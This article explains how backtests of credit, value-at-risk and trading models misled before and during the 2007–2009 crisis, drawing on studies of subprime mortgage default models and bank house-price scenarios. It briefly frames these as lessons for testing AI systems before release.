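# How backtests of credit, risk and trading models misled in 2007 to 2009 and in 2020, and what follows for testing AI systems before release

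## What a backtest measures and what it assumes

A backtest runs a model or strategy on past data and compares its outputs with what happened. Banks backtest the models that estimate which borrowers will default and how much a trading desk could lose in a day. Investment funds backtest their rules for buying and selling. Backtesting is attractive because it is fast. A lender that tested a model on new loans would wait years for the results, while old loans have already been repaid or defaulted.

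Many models that had passed backtests in calm years failed in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and others failed in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets. Developers of AI systems have a related problem, because they must judge before release how a system will behave in conditions that their tests may not include. The financial cases are useful for studying this problem because their outcomes are known.

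### Three systems and how their builders test them

A credit scorecard turns facts about an applicant into points and adds them up. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners whose text dates from March 2007, describes how one is usually built. The modeller takes a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. Statistical analysis picks out the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad, and each answer on the application or entry in the credit file earns a number of points. The lender refuses credit below a cut-off score and can also set interest rates from an odds chart, which shows the share of borrowers at each score who go bad. To test the scorecard, the modeller scores accounts whose outcome is known and checks whether the low scorers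 defaulted more often. The rejected applicants never had a loan, so part of the data is the modeller's inference about how they would have behaved.

A value-at-risk (VaR) model estimates the loss that a portfolio will exceed with only a stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is $10 million, its losses should exceed $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks use VaR to limit how much risk their traders take, and regulators use it to set capital requirements. Backtesting a VaR model means counting exceptions, the days when the loss was larger than the estimate. A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct 99% model should produce two or three exceptions a year. *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2005) describes a 1996 rule under which too many exceptions raise the multiplier that turns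 a bank's VaR into required capital.

At the end of each month, a rule-based trading strategy might buy the tenth of stocks that rose most over the past year and bet against the tenth that rose least. Its backtest steps through old prices month by month, works out the trades the rule would have made with the information available on each date, subtracts trading costs, and reports the average return and the worst loss. Because none of these trades took place, the analyst has to assume that the fund could have bought and sold at the recorded prices without moving them, which is reasonable for a small fund and less so for a large one.

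### Which data the test uses

An in-sample test runs the model on the data that the modeller used to fit it. An out-of-sample test uses cases that the modeller kept aside, and an out-of-time test uses cases from a later period. Suppose a lender has 100,000 loans from 2001 to 2004 and fits a scorecard on 70,000 of them. Testing the scorecard on the other 30,000 is out-of-sample, while testing it on loans from 2005 is both out-of-sample and out-of-time.

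Regulators use different terms. The FDIC manual defines back-testing as a comparison over a sample period that was not used in development, and calls this out-of-sample testing. Workshop slides from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2006), which supervises US national banks, distinguish between an "in-time" sample, which the modeller draws at random from the development data, and an out-of-time sample, which has different dates. The difference matters because a random hold-out sample comes from the same years as the loans used for fitting, with the same unemployment, interest rates and house prices.

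Hold-out data do catch some faults, and they are the standard defence against overfitting, which means choosing a model because it matches chance patterns in the data. The OCC slides give a simulated example with 10,000 borrowers whose defaults depend on six known factors. The slides score each model from 0 to 100 on how well it separates defaulters from the rest. A model with the right six factors scored 94.9 on the development data and 93.6 on the validation data. Another model, which left out one real factor and included an irrelevant one, scored 82.0 in development and 57.6 in validation. On the development data alone, the second model looks only somewhat weaker than the first, but much of its apparent skill would not carry over to new borrowers.

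### The assumption all these tests share

Each of these tests supports a forecast only if the process that made the test data will also make the future data. A regime change is a lasting or sudden change in that process, so that past frequencies or relationships stop holding. It helps to split the process in two. Write *x* for what the model takes in about a case and *y* for the outcome. Then

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*),

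where P(*x*) is how often each kind of case turns up and P(*y* | *x*) is how often that kind of case ends in, say, default. Either part can change on its own, and both can change because people respond to the model.

A change in the mix of cases alters P(*x*). Suppose a lender's scorecard sorts borrowers into three bands that default at 1%, 3% and 9% a year. If 60% of its loans are in the safest band, 30% in the middle and 10% in the riskiest, 2.4% of its loans default each year. If the lender expands and the shares become 30%, 40% and 30%, the default rate rises to 4.2%, although the scorecard is as accurate as before. This is the mildest kind of failure, since the lender can see the new mix in its applications before anyone defaults. The failure is serious when the new borrowers differ in ways the application does not record. The FDIC manual tells banks not to rely on models developed solely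 on prime borrowers when they lend to subprime borrowers, whose credit records are weaker.

A change in the relationship between inputs and outcome alters P(*y* | *x*), so borrowers with the same score now default at a different rate. In the manual's credit card example, people short of money in a recession may pay the debts secured on their property before they pay the card issuer. A card scorecard fitted in good years will then understate defaults even if the mix of applicants is unchanged, and the lender finds this out only as borrowers default. US supervisors now ask for monitoring of both kinds of change. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes ongoing monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when clients, products or market conditions change.

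People and markets can also react to the use of the model. The general argument comes from the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and is known as the Lucas critique. Economists of the time described the economy with equations of the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = F(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ),

in which next period's state depends on the present state *y*, on policy and other outside influences *x*, on random shocks ε and on parameters θ. (Here *y* and *x* are quantities for a whole economy.) They estimated θ from past data, held it fixed and simulated new policies. Lucas objected that θ sums up the decisions of people who plan ahead, and that their plans depend on the policy they expect. If λ describes the policy rule, the parameters are really θ(λ), and a government that changes λ changes θ as well.

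The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation and employment to rise together. In Lucas's version, firms produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general inflation for stronger demand for its own product. If firms expect 2% inflation and it turns out to be 5%, output rises above trend in proportion to the three-point surprise. An economist looking at decades of such surprises would see a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if a government acted on it and held inflation at 5%, firms would come to expect 5% and output would return to trend.

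The errors can be large. Lucas calculated that a tax credit on investment has an effect on the capital stock firms want that is about seven times greater if they expect the credit to be brief than if they expect it to last, because a brief credit gives them a reason to buy at once. He wrote that using such models to compare policy rules is invalid "regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period" or in short-term forecasting. Forecasters kept their short-term forecasts accurate by adjusting the equations to recent errors, which is sensible but does not test what a new policy would do.

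Lucas was writing about governments, and thought the critique was only occasionally important for short-term forecasts. Applying it to a bank or a fund is an argument by analogy, in which the cut-off score or trading rule takes the place of the policy, and applicants, brokers and rival funds are the people who adapt. The analogy is fairly close. A broker who learns that a score of 620 secures approval has a reason to raise clients' scores to 620 in ways that don't improve their ability to repay, and when a fund finds a profitable rule in old prices, other funds have often found it too. Researchers give changed behaviour by lenders as one explanation for the failure of mortgage default models before 2008. The critique does not cover events such as a pandemic, which are not responses to a model.

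### Ranking power and calibration

Ranking power is how well a model orders cases from safer to riskier. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A model can lose calibration and still rank cases well.

In the earlier example of the lender with three score bands, suppose that default rates triple in a bad year and that the lender loses 60 of every 100 it has lent to a borrower who defaults. On top of its funding and running costs, it charges each band a margin equal to the loss it expects in a calm year, plus 1 for profit. For the safest band, that margin is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 per 100 lent.

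| Score band | Share of loans | Default rate, calm year | Margin per 100 lent | Default rate, bad year | Loss per 100 lent, bad year | Result per 100 lent, bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 60% | 1% | 1.6 | 3% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Middle | 30% | 3% | 2.8 | 9% | 5.4 | −2.6 |
| Riskiest | 10% | 9% | 6.4 | 27% | 16.2 | −9.8 |

In the bad year, the order of the bands is unchanged, but the lender loses money on all three. Over the whole portfolio, it makes 1.00 per 100 lent in a calm year and loses 1.88 per 100 in the bad year.

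A common measure of ranking power, the area under the curve (AUC), would not show this. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. For this portfolio it is about 0.72 in the calm year and 0.73 in the bad year, so a validator who looked at nothing else would record a slight improvement. By design, the AUC does not depend on the share of defaulters in the sample. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision counts this as an advantage because it lets analysts compare portfolios with different default rates.

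In the example, the ranking survives because every band's rate triples. A real shock may hit some borrowers much harder than others and change the ranking too, but the ranking usually holds up better than the predicted rates. According to the FDIC manual, the ranking by credit score should generally hold from one bank to another, while the default rate at a given score differs. In its illustration, a chart predicts 1 bad account in 20, but the bank finds 5 in 20.

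A lender that only wants to turn away its worst applicants can rely on a model that ranks them well, but a lender that sets interest rates or capital from the predicted probabilities also needs those probabilities to be accurate. The Basel paper describes pricing and capital as the main uses of bank rating systems. The usual tests did not match those uses. According to the FDIC manual, a model that shows separation and rank ordering on the hold-out sample "is considered valid". An OCC workshop programme described the industry's accepted methods as designed primarily to assess discriminatory power, or the ability to rank. The Basel paper concluded in 2005 that no really powerful tests of calibration existed and that it was doubtful anyone could develop them.

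### Why a million loans can be one observation

The reason for that doubt is that defaults are not independent. Loans outstanding in the same year share the same economy, and a recession pushes up defaults on all of them together. If *N* loans each default with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two defaults is ρ, the variance of the year's default rate is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)ρ].

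If loans are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. With even a small correlation, it stops shrinking. For a million independent loans with a default probability of 3%, the default rate would typically miss 3% by less than 0.02 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.01, it typically misses by about 1.7 points, the same as for a hundred independent loans. The lender learns almost nothing from the other 999,900 loans about the average default rate over good and bad years, but they are very useful for learning which borrowers are riskier than others within the year observed. This is a large part of why ranking is much easier to test than calibration.

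A backtest of the level therefore depends on the number of separate years in the data, and credit data cover few. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision notes that ten yearly default rates are considered a long series, and that the capital rules being drafted at the time would accept five. If a severe downturn has a 1 in 20 chance of occurring each year, independently of other years, a ten-year record will contain none about 60% of the time, and a five-year record about 77% of the time.

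The same paper describes VaR tests as far more reliable, because they produce about 250 daily results a year and it reports no strong evidence that the results depended on one another. That reasoning is fair for ordinary days, but 250 days from a calm year provide little evidence about a panic, and VaR exceptions clustered in 2007 and 2008.

An out-of-time test does not solve this by itself. A scorecard fitted on loans from 2001 to 2004 and tested on loans from 2005 is tested on later data but in much the same housing market, because US house prices were rising in all of those years. If a lender's mortgage records cover only such a period, no statistical method can estimate from them alone how a national fall in prices would affect defaults, even with a million loans. The lender would have to base that estimate on data from other countries, older records or an assumption.

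Older records may describe an economy that no longer exists. Lucas noticed that forecasters in the 1970s rarely checked their post-war equations against the annual figures for 1929 to 1946, which were easy to obtain and covered the Depression and the war. In theory, those extreme years should have been the most informative. He did not blame the forecasters, whose short-term predictions were good without the older figures. In March 2007, the FDIC manual described the corresponding risk for lenders, which is that a model built during strong growth may be poorly suited to a recession if its data include none.

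## Mortgage default models fitted before the lending boom

After 2000, US lenders made many more subprime mortgages and kept a smaller share of them. In securitization, a lender sells its loans into a pool, and investors buy securities that pay out of the borrowers' repayments. The securitized share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors and rating agencies had no contact with the borrowers and judged the loans with statistical default models. The models predicted far fewer defaults than occurred.

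In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) measured this kind of error by fitting a default model to loans from before the boom and applying it to later ones. They present the result as an example of the Lucas critique, in which a change in lenders' behaviour altered the link between a borrower's recorded characteristics and the chance of default.

### A model frozen in 2000

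The data cover more than 90% of securitized subprime loans, and the main results concern loans for buying a first home. The two inputs that matter most here are the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio. The FICO score summarises a person's credit record in a number, nearly always between 500 and 800, that is higher for safer borrowers. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Neither includes the borrower's income. Borrowers prove their income and assets on a full-documentation loan, but give no proof of income, and sometimes none of assets, on a low-documentation loan.

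Rajan and colleagues fitted a logit model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. It has the form

P(default within 24 months) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·*X*)),

where *X* holds the score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of loan, and β holds the weights, with a separate set for low-documentation loans. They chose 24 months because FICO scores are designed to predict trouble over two years. On full-documentation loans, a score 100 points higher cut the odds of default by about 60%, and an interest rate one point higher raised them by about a quarter. They then froze the weights and predicted defaults for each later vintage, meaning all the loans issued in one year. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the mean error.

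| Vintage | Average FICO score | Average loan-to-value ratio | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 84.6 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 624 | 85.6 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 637 | 87.0 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 639 | 86.6 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 639 | 86.3 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 636 | 87.0 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

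The frozen model missed a quarter of the defaults on 2001 loans, more than half of those on 2004 loans and more than three quarters of those on 2006 loans. The last figure is probably too low, because the data ended in May 2008 and loans from the second half of 2006 had less than 24 months to default.

The 2003 and 2006 vintages had almost the same average credit score and loan-to-value ratio, yet the 2006 vintage defaulted nearly three times as often. The share of low-documentation loans differed modestly, at 39% and 44%. An analyst who compared the two vintages on these measures would have expected similar losses.

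Part of the error in the early vintages may come from how the model uses interest rates. Its predicted default rate halved between the 2001 and 2004 vintages, and higher credit scores explain only about a third of that fall under the model's weights. Market interest rates were also falling. Because the weights link a low rate to a safe borrower, a general fall in rates lowers the predicted default rate even if borrowers are no safer. This can't explain why the errors grew so much in 2005 and 2006, when market rates were rising.

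Refitting the model every year reduced its errors but still left them large. When Rajan and colleagues fitted it to all loans from 1997 to 2004, the error on 2005 loans fell from 14.7 points to 8.3. When they included loans up to 2005, the error on 2006 loans fell from 25.5 points to 15.1. A lender refitting the model in real time would probably have done worse, because these tests had look-ahead leakage, meaning they used information that nobody had at the simulated date. In January 2006 a lender would have had complete 24-month records only for loans made by January 2004, but the refitted model also used the later defaults of 2005 borrowers.

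Rajan and colleagues also tested the model within the earlier period. They fitted it to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults on those from 1999, then added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults for 2000. The mean errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, against actual default rates of 11.0% and 11.9%, and neither error was statistically distinguishable from zero. For full-documentation loans, the error was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000. A bank that ran this out-of-time test would have had good reason to approve the model. The test also included some economic stress, since the loans from 2000 went through the 2001 US recession during their first 24 months.

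All these figures are from the 2009 draft. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), reports the same pattern of underprediction and adds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

### Why the same score came to describe a riskier borrower

The explanation depends on the distinction between hard and soft information. Hard information is what a lender can pass on for an investor to check, such as a credit score or a tax return. Soft information is what a loan officer may learn but can't prove to an outsider, such as that the applicant's job is at risk or that the appraiser has inflated the house's value. Collecting soft information takes time, and investors will not pay more for a loan because the lender says it looked carefully.

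Selling more of its loans can lead a lender to stop checking for problems that credit scores miss. Suppose 100 people with a score of 600 apply for loans of equal size. Ninety default 6% of the time, and ten have a hidden problem and default 60% of the time. Each default costs the loan's holder 60 of every 100 lent. Finding and rejecting those ten avoids losses of 10% × 60% × 60 = 3.6 per 100 of lending requested, ignoring the interest they would have paid. Suppose the search costs 1 per 100. A lender that sells 35% of its loans still bears 65% of the losses, so the search saves it 2.3 and is worth doing. A lender that sells 85% saves only about 0.5, so it stops searching. The default rate among borrowers with a score of 600 then rises from 6% to 11.4%, although nothing in the applicants' recorded data has changed.

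The theoretical model in the draft has the same logic. Its lender sees hard information for free, can pay for soft information and sells a given share of its loans. Rajan and colleagues prove that the lender screens efficiently only if that share is low enough, and that above a higher threshold it can rely on hard information alone. The investors in the model know that lenders have stopped screening and pay accordingly, so the losses fall on people who keep using a regression from the earlier period.

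The model did well when tested on 1999 and 2000 loans because lenders were still keeping most of their subprime loans, as they had in the years used for fitting. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios in both periods therefore described borrowers who had passed the same unrecorded check. The model had no variable for that check, but the omission didn't matter while lenders were still doing it.

It also explains where the errors should be largest. Suppose that in the example only one applicant in 100 with a score of 720 has a hidden problem. Searching would then save 0.36 per 100 and cost 1, so the lender wouldn't search even if it kept every loan, and securitization would make no difference to this group. Searching is worth paying for when borrowers have low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Full documentation puts the borrower's job, income and assets on record, which leaves less for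 a loan officer to discover.

The errors followed this pattern. A credit score 70 points lower went with an error about 0.9 percentage points larger on 2001 loans and about 8 percentage points larger on 2006 loans. On 2006 loans, a loan-to-value ratio 10 percentage points higher went with an error about 2 percentage points larger. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anything that multiplied every borrower's default rate would also produce the largest errors among the riskiest borrowers.

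The comparison by documentation is more informative, because low-documentation borrowers had higher credit scores and lower loan-to-value ratios on average. With separate models refitted each year, the errors on the two kinds of loan were about equal for 2001 and 2002. For 2004, the error was 5.2 points on low-documentation loans and 3.5 on full-documentation loans, and for 2006 the errors were 20.1 and 9.8 points respectively. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same zip codes, so local house prices and unemployment are unlikely to explain the whole difference unless low-documentation borrowers were more sensitive to them.

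Some evidence conflicts with this. *What went wrong with subprime loans in 2006?* (2007), a Marginal Revolution blog post about a study of roughly half of all US subprime mortgages, noted that low-documentation loans did not seem to have worsened disproportionately in 2006. But the study followed those loans for much less time than Rajan and colleagues, whose records ran to May 2008.

Interest rates on new loans show what information lenders were using at the time. Credit score and loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3% of the variation in rates between subprime borrowers in 1997 and 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. Rajan and colleagues conclude that loan officers had stopped adjusting the rate for what they learned about the applicant. Lenders did charge for the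 risks they recorded. Ten more points of loan-to-value ratio added about 0.3 percentage points to the rate in 1997 and about 1.15 in 2006, which fits the finding quoted by Marginal Revolution that lenders knew high loan-to-value borrowers were becoming riskier and raised their rates.

Rajan and colleagues considered two other reasons why borrowers with the same score might have become riskier. Cheaper funding could have made riskier borrowers profitable, but then interest rates should have varied more among borrowers with the same score, and they varied less. Borrowers could also have inflated their scores before applying, but then scores should have dropped soon after the loan, especially among low scorers. In a second dataset, such drops were more common among high scorers.

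The study's main weakness is that soft information doesn't appear in the data. Its loss has to be inferred from interest rates and the models' errors, and many other things changed as securitization rose, so its effect is hard to isolate. A study by Keys and colleagues avoids some of this difficulty. As Rajan and colleagues describe it, they compared portfolios with similar recorded risk and found more defaults in the one that lenders were more likely to securitize. Together, the two studies make it likely that securitization weakened screening, but they don't establish how much of the rise in defaults this caused.

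The rating agencies don't seem to have allowed for the change. A pool of mortgages protects its AAA securities with a cushion of junior securities that absorb losses first. If the agencies had foreseen the problem, we would expect them to have required thicker cushions for the pools on which the refitted model would fail worst. Among 2005 and 2006 pools with many low-documentation loans, the draft finds at best a weak relationship between the thickness of the cushion and how badly the model failed. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60%.

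### How much of the error securitization explains

Falling house prices are the main rival explanation. Rajan and colleagues tested it by giving the refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. The error fell from 8.3 points to 4.9 on 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 on 2006 loans, so about half the error remained. House prices made little difference for the 2001 to 2004 vintages. National prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, and the model was already missing more than half the defaults on 2004 loans.

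The remaining half may reflect falling house prices as well as securitization. The model's estimate of the effect of prices came mostly from years in which they rose, so it may understate the damage done by a fall. State averages also miss larger falls in some towns. Rajan and colleagues accept that securitization and house prices may have reinforced each other. The errors on loans from 2001 to 2004 are better evidence for their account, because falling prices can't have caused them.

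Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, question the explanation on different grounds. They used millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including prime loans, loans that banks kept and loans sold to the government-backed agencies. They fitted a model to each year's loans and tested it on loans from each of the other years. A model fitted to 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37% for purchases and 52% for refinancings. (These are percentages of the actual number of defaults, whereas Rajan and colleagues give percentage points.) When Kiefer and Mayock gave the model the actual paths of house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment, the shortfalls shrank to 12% and 32%.

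The models also overpredicted defaults. A model fitted to 2007 purchase loans predicted more than four times as many defaults on 2015 loans as occurred. Even with the actual economic data, a model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42% for purchases and 52% for refinancings. Private securitization had almost disappeared by then, so Kiefer and Mayock find that it doesn't satisfactorily explain why these models failed. They suggest that the links between a borrower's characteristics when the loan is made, the borrower's expectations and later economic events are always changing.

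They are right that default models can fail without a securitization boom. But their data begin in 2004, when the boom was well under way, so they can't repeat the test of a model fitted before it. General instability also doesn't explain why errors grew faster on low-documentation loans. The loss of screening was most likely one of several changes that made the models fail, and a large one in the subprime market.

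The weights changed a great deal between the 2007 and 2016 vintages. In the 2007 vintage, borrowers with no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60% of the home's value, with other recorded factors held equal. In the 2016 vintage, the difference was less than one percentage point. Part of that drop occurred because the default rate on purchase loans fell from 11.8% to 1.8%, and differences in percentage points shrink when defaults become rare.

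The two teams also disagree about whether more historical data would help. Rajan and colleagues argue that a longer series can make the problem worse, because it averages over periods with different lending behaviour. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on data from a mixture of economic conditions generally made logit models more stable. Such a mixture can protect a lender against conditions that resemble part of the past, but it would not have helped with a change in screening that was new in 2001.

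### What happened to credit scores

After the crisis, critics blamed FICO scores for failing to identify risky home buyers. The researcher Yuliya Demyanyk used the record of subprime mortgages in 2008 to question the scores' effectiveness. In *Credit Scoring and Loan Default*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015) tested the narrower question of whether borrowers with higher scores still defaulted less often than those with lower scores.

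They took more than seven million subprime mortgages from 2000 to 2006 and sorted them into bands of FICO scores, such as 540 to 579 and 580 to 619. For each vintage, they calculated the share of loans in each band that went two years without falling 90 days behind. They judged the score by the difference in that share between neighbouring bands. Because both bands come from the same vintage, a bad year for all borrowers doesn't in itself make the score look worse.

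In the raw data, the difference between low score bands shrank in later vintages, so the score became worse at separating weak borrowers from slightly less weak ones. The difference between high bands grew. The deterioration in the low bands disappeared once Bhardwaj and Sengupta controlled for the loan-to-value ratio, documentation, unemployment, whether the borrower owed more than the home was worth, and other factors.

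The reason is that, in later years, lenders were more likely to give borrowers with higher scores loans with small down payments or little documentation, as if the score made up for the other risks. If a lender gives its 560-score borrowers ordinary loans and its 600-score borrowers riskier ones, the two groups' default rates will move closer together, even though the second group would still be safer with the same loans. This trade-off grew stronger over time, especially at low scores.

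The scores therefore still ranked borrowers on similar loans in similar conditions, but they would have become less useful to a lender that sorted its weakest applicants by score alone. The default model of Rajan and colleagues, which combined the score with other facts, also lost ranking power. They regressed actual defaults on the model's predictions, a test that would barely change if every prediction were off by the same amount. The pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well a model separates defaulters from the rest, was 7% on the loans used for fitting. It fell to about 3% on 2001 loans and 1% on 2006 loans.

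Calibration failed more plainly, since any fixed conversion from FICO scores to default rates would have been badly wrong for either the 2003 or the 2006 vintage. Bhardwaj and Sengupta stress that researchers and the credit industry treat a FICO score as a ranking that does not correspond to a fixed default rate.

### Credit card forecasts during the crisis

Some consumer credit models did well in the same years. Khandani, Kim and Lo (2010), in *Consumer Credit Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms*, studied a sample of customers of a large commercial bank from January 2005 to April 2009. They combined the customers' transactions with credit bureau data and used machine learning to find patterns, without assuming that each factor had a steady, additive effect. They forecast which credit card holders would fall behind or default, and tested the forecasts out of sample.

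In a linear regression, the forecasts explained 85% of the variation in actual delinquencies. Using conservative assumptions about costs and benefits, Khandani and colleagues estimated that a bank using these forecasts to cut credit lines would have saved 6% to 25% of its total losses.

The 85% does not measure calibration. If three groups of customers had delinquency rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, and a model forecast 1%, 2% and 3%, the regression would explain 100% of the variation even though every forecast was half the true rate. The estimate of savings is closer to what a bank needs to know, but it also depends mostly on how well the model ranks customers.

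A card issuer also has an easier task, because it keeps receiving data about existing customers and can cut a credit line when their behaviour changes. The kind of mortgage model that failed has to predict the next two years using only the facts recorded when the loan was made. Fresh data probably mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When Kiefer and Mayock applied a random forest, another flexible machine-learning method, to the facts known when a mortgage was made, its out-of-time predictions were usually worse than those of the logit model, even when the true path of house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment was supplied.

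## House-price scenarios and the stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A forecast of mortgage defaults depends on a forecast of house prices. It can therefore fail because prices take an unexpected path, or because borrowers react to prices differently from what the model assumes. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, tried to work out which of these errors misled investors in subprime mortgages. With *f* for foreclosures, *p* for house prices and *t* for time, they wrote

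d*f*/d*t* = d*f*/d*p* × d*p*/d*t*.

The change in foreclosures over time equals their sensitivity to house prices multiplied by the change in house prices. If each 1% fall in prices adds half a percentage point to the foreclosure rate, a 10% fall adds five points. An analyst who knows the sensitivity exactly but expects prices to rise will forecast fewer foreclosures.

### What an analyst could have forecast in 2005

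The sensitivity of defaults to house prices is hard to estimate from boom years. An owner in financial trouble whose house is worth more than the mortgage can sell it and repay the loan, so a further rise in its price has little effect on the risk of default. An owner who owes more than the house is worth can't repay the loan from the sale alone. The national data on subprime loans began in the late 1990s and contained almost no such owners.

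Gerardi and colleagues fitted industry-style default models to data up to the end of 2004, as an analyst could have done at the start of 2005, then predicted defaults for 2005 to 2007. They gave the models the actual paths of house prices, interest rates, unemployment and oil prices, so that a wrong price forecast could not explain any error.

On the national data, the model predicted that 9.3% of loans from 2005 would default within 36 months, against 7.9% of loans from 2004. The actual increase was much larger, because the model predicted too many defaults on the 2004 loans and too few on the 2005 loans. It also predicted that the share of loans repaid early would drop from 68% to 57%, leaving more loans that could default.

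The researchers also used property records from Massachusetts, which follow each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. Loan data make defaults look rarer, because an owner who refinances twice and then loses the house may appear as two successful loans and one default, while the property records show one foreclosure. The Massachusetts records also cover the early 1990s, after house prices in the state had fallen by more than 20%. The table gives the share of actual foreclosures among subprime buyers by the end of 2007 that the models predicted.

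| Data used for fitting | Buyers in 2004 | Buyers in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2004 | a little over half | one third |
| 2000 to 2004 | almost 85% | 63% |

The model fitted to the longer history did worse, although only that history included a fall in prices. Few people bought homes with subprime loans in the early 1990s, and the model estimated that subprime buyers were 3.4 times as likely as other buyers to lose their homes, compared with 5.5 times in the estimate based on data from 2000 to 2004. This supports Rajan and colleagues' warning that a longer series can average over different kinds of lending.

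The model fitted to data from 2000 to 2004 had to extrapolate, because those data included virtually no owners who owed more than their houses were worth. It extended a curve fitted to owners with positive equity, and the curve happened to have about the right shape. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Nicholas Souleles pointed out that analysts could not have known in advance which shape would work.

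Gerardi and colleagues conclude that the models of 2005 would have predicted large losses if analysts had known how prices would move. The Massachusetts results support this fairly well, but the national results support it less well, because a rise from 7.9% to 9.3% would have suggested a bad year but hardly a crisis.

### The meltdown scenario

Some banks had calculated what a fall in house prices would do. Gerardi and colleagues read reports that analysts at five large investment banks wrote between 2004 and 2006. In August 2005, analysts at one of these banks, which their paper calls Bank B, assigned probabilities to five scenarios for securities backed by subprime loans from that year.

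| Scenario | Annual growth of house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | 8% | 15% |
| Base | slowing to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% |

The analysts estimated that losses in the meltdown scenario would reach about 17% of the original loans. Over the next three years, house prices fell slightly faster than the scenario assumed. By late 2008, the market price of insurance against losses on such securities implied a loss of about 18%.

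The bank's estimate of the sensitivity was therefore very good, but it gave the scenario little weight in its overall view. At a 5% probability, a 17% loss adds less than 0.9 percentage points to the expected loss. The analysts did not discuss the scenario's consequences, although their own tables implied widespread defaults and downgrades, even among highly rated securities.

Bank C's analysts estimated how delinquencies varied with house prices by comparing cities. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by 6% since the loans were made, 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88%, only 2% were behind. The analysts did not extend this pattern to a 20% fall in prices. Doing so gives a delinquency rate of 35%, and the actual rate for comparable loans in 2008 was 39%.

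The rating agency Standard & Poor's was an exception. In September 2005 it tested a fall in house prices of 30% on the coasts and 10% in the interior, and estimated losses of 5.8%. Bank A's analysts calculated losses more than twice as high for the same scenario. Deborah Lucas, another commentator on the paper, suggested that the agency had understood how prices affected each loan but underestimated how strongly defaults would cluster. That could explain its confidence in the highly rated securities, but not its low estimate for the loans as a whole, because clustering changes the spread of possible losses without changing their average.

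Most analysts thought house prices were very unlikely to fall nationally. Bank A wrote in December 2005 that "the risk of a national decline of home prices appears remote", because average US prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Analysts at Bank E had objected a month earlier that this kind of argument held only for prices not adjusted for inflation.

Lucas doubted that the reports showed what investors believed. Banks use research to sell securities, so their analysts had reason to play down the chance of a crash. She thought the evidence pointed more to deliberate risk-taking, because investors were accepting unusually low returns on all kinds of risky debt. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, blame over-optimistic beliefs about house prices. They note that mortgage intermediaries kept much of the risk and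 that their losses nearly brought down the financial system in 2008. Firms that expected a crash would probably not have kept so much of the risk, though some may have accepted a small chance of ruin in return for several profitable years.

### Whether standard tools gave a warning

A bank doesn't have to expect a crash to prepare for one. Löffler (2008), in *Caught in the Housing Crash*, asked whether a risk manager using textbook methods in 2005 would have included a crash among the scenarios the bank had to survive. The main model was

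*y*ₜ = *a* + ρ*y*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

in which *y* is the quarterly percentage change in house prices, *a* is a constant, ρ measures how much of one quarter's growth carries over to the next, and ε is a random shock. Löffler fitted the model to data up to June 2005 and simulated 100,000 possible paths for the next three years.

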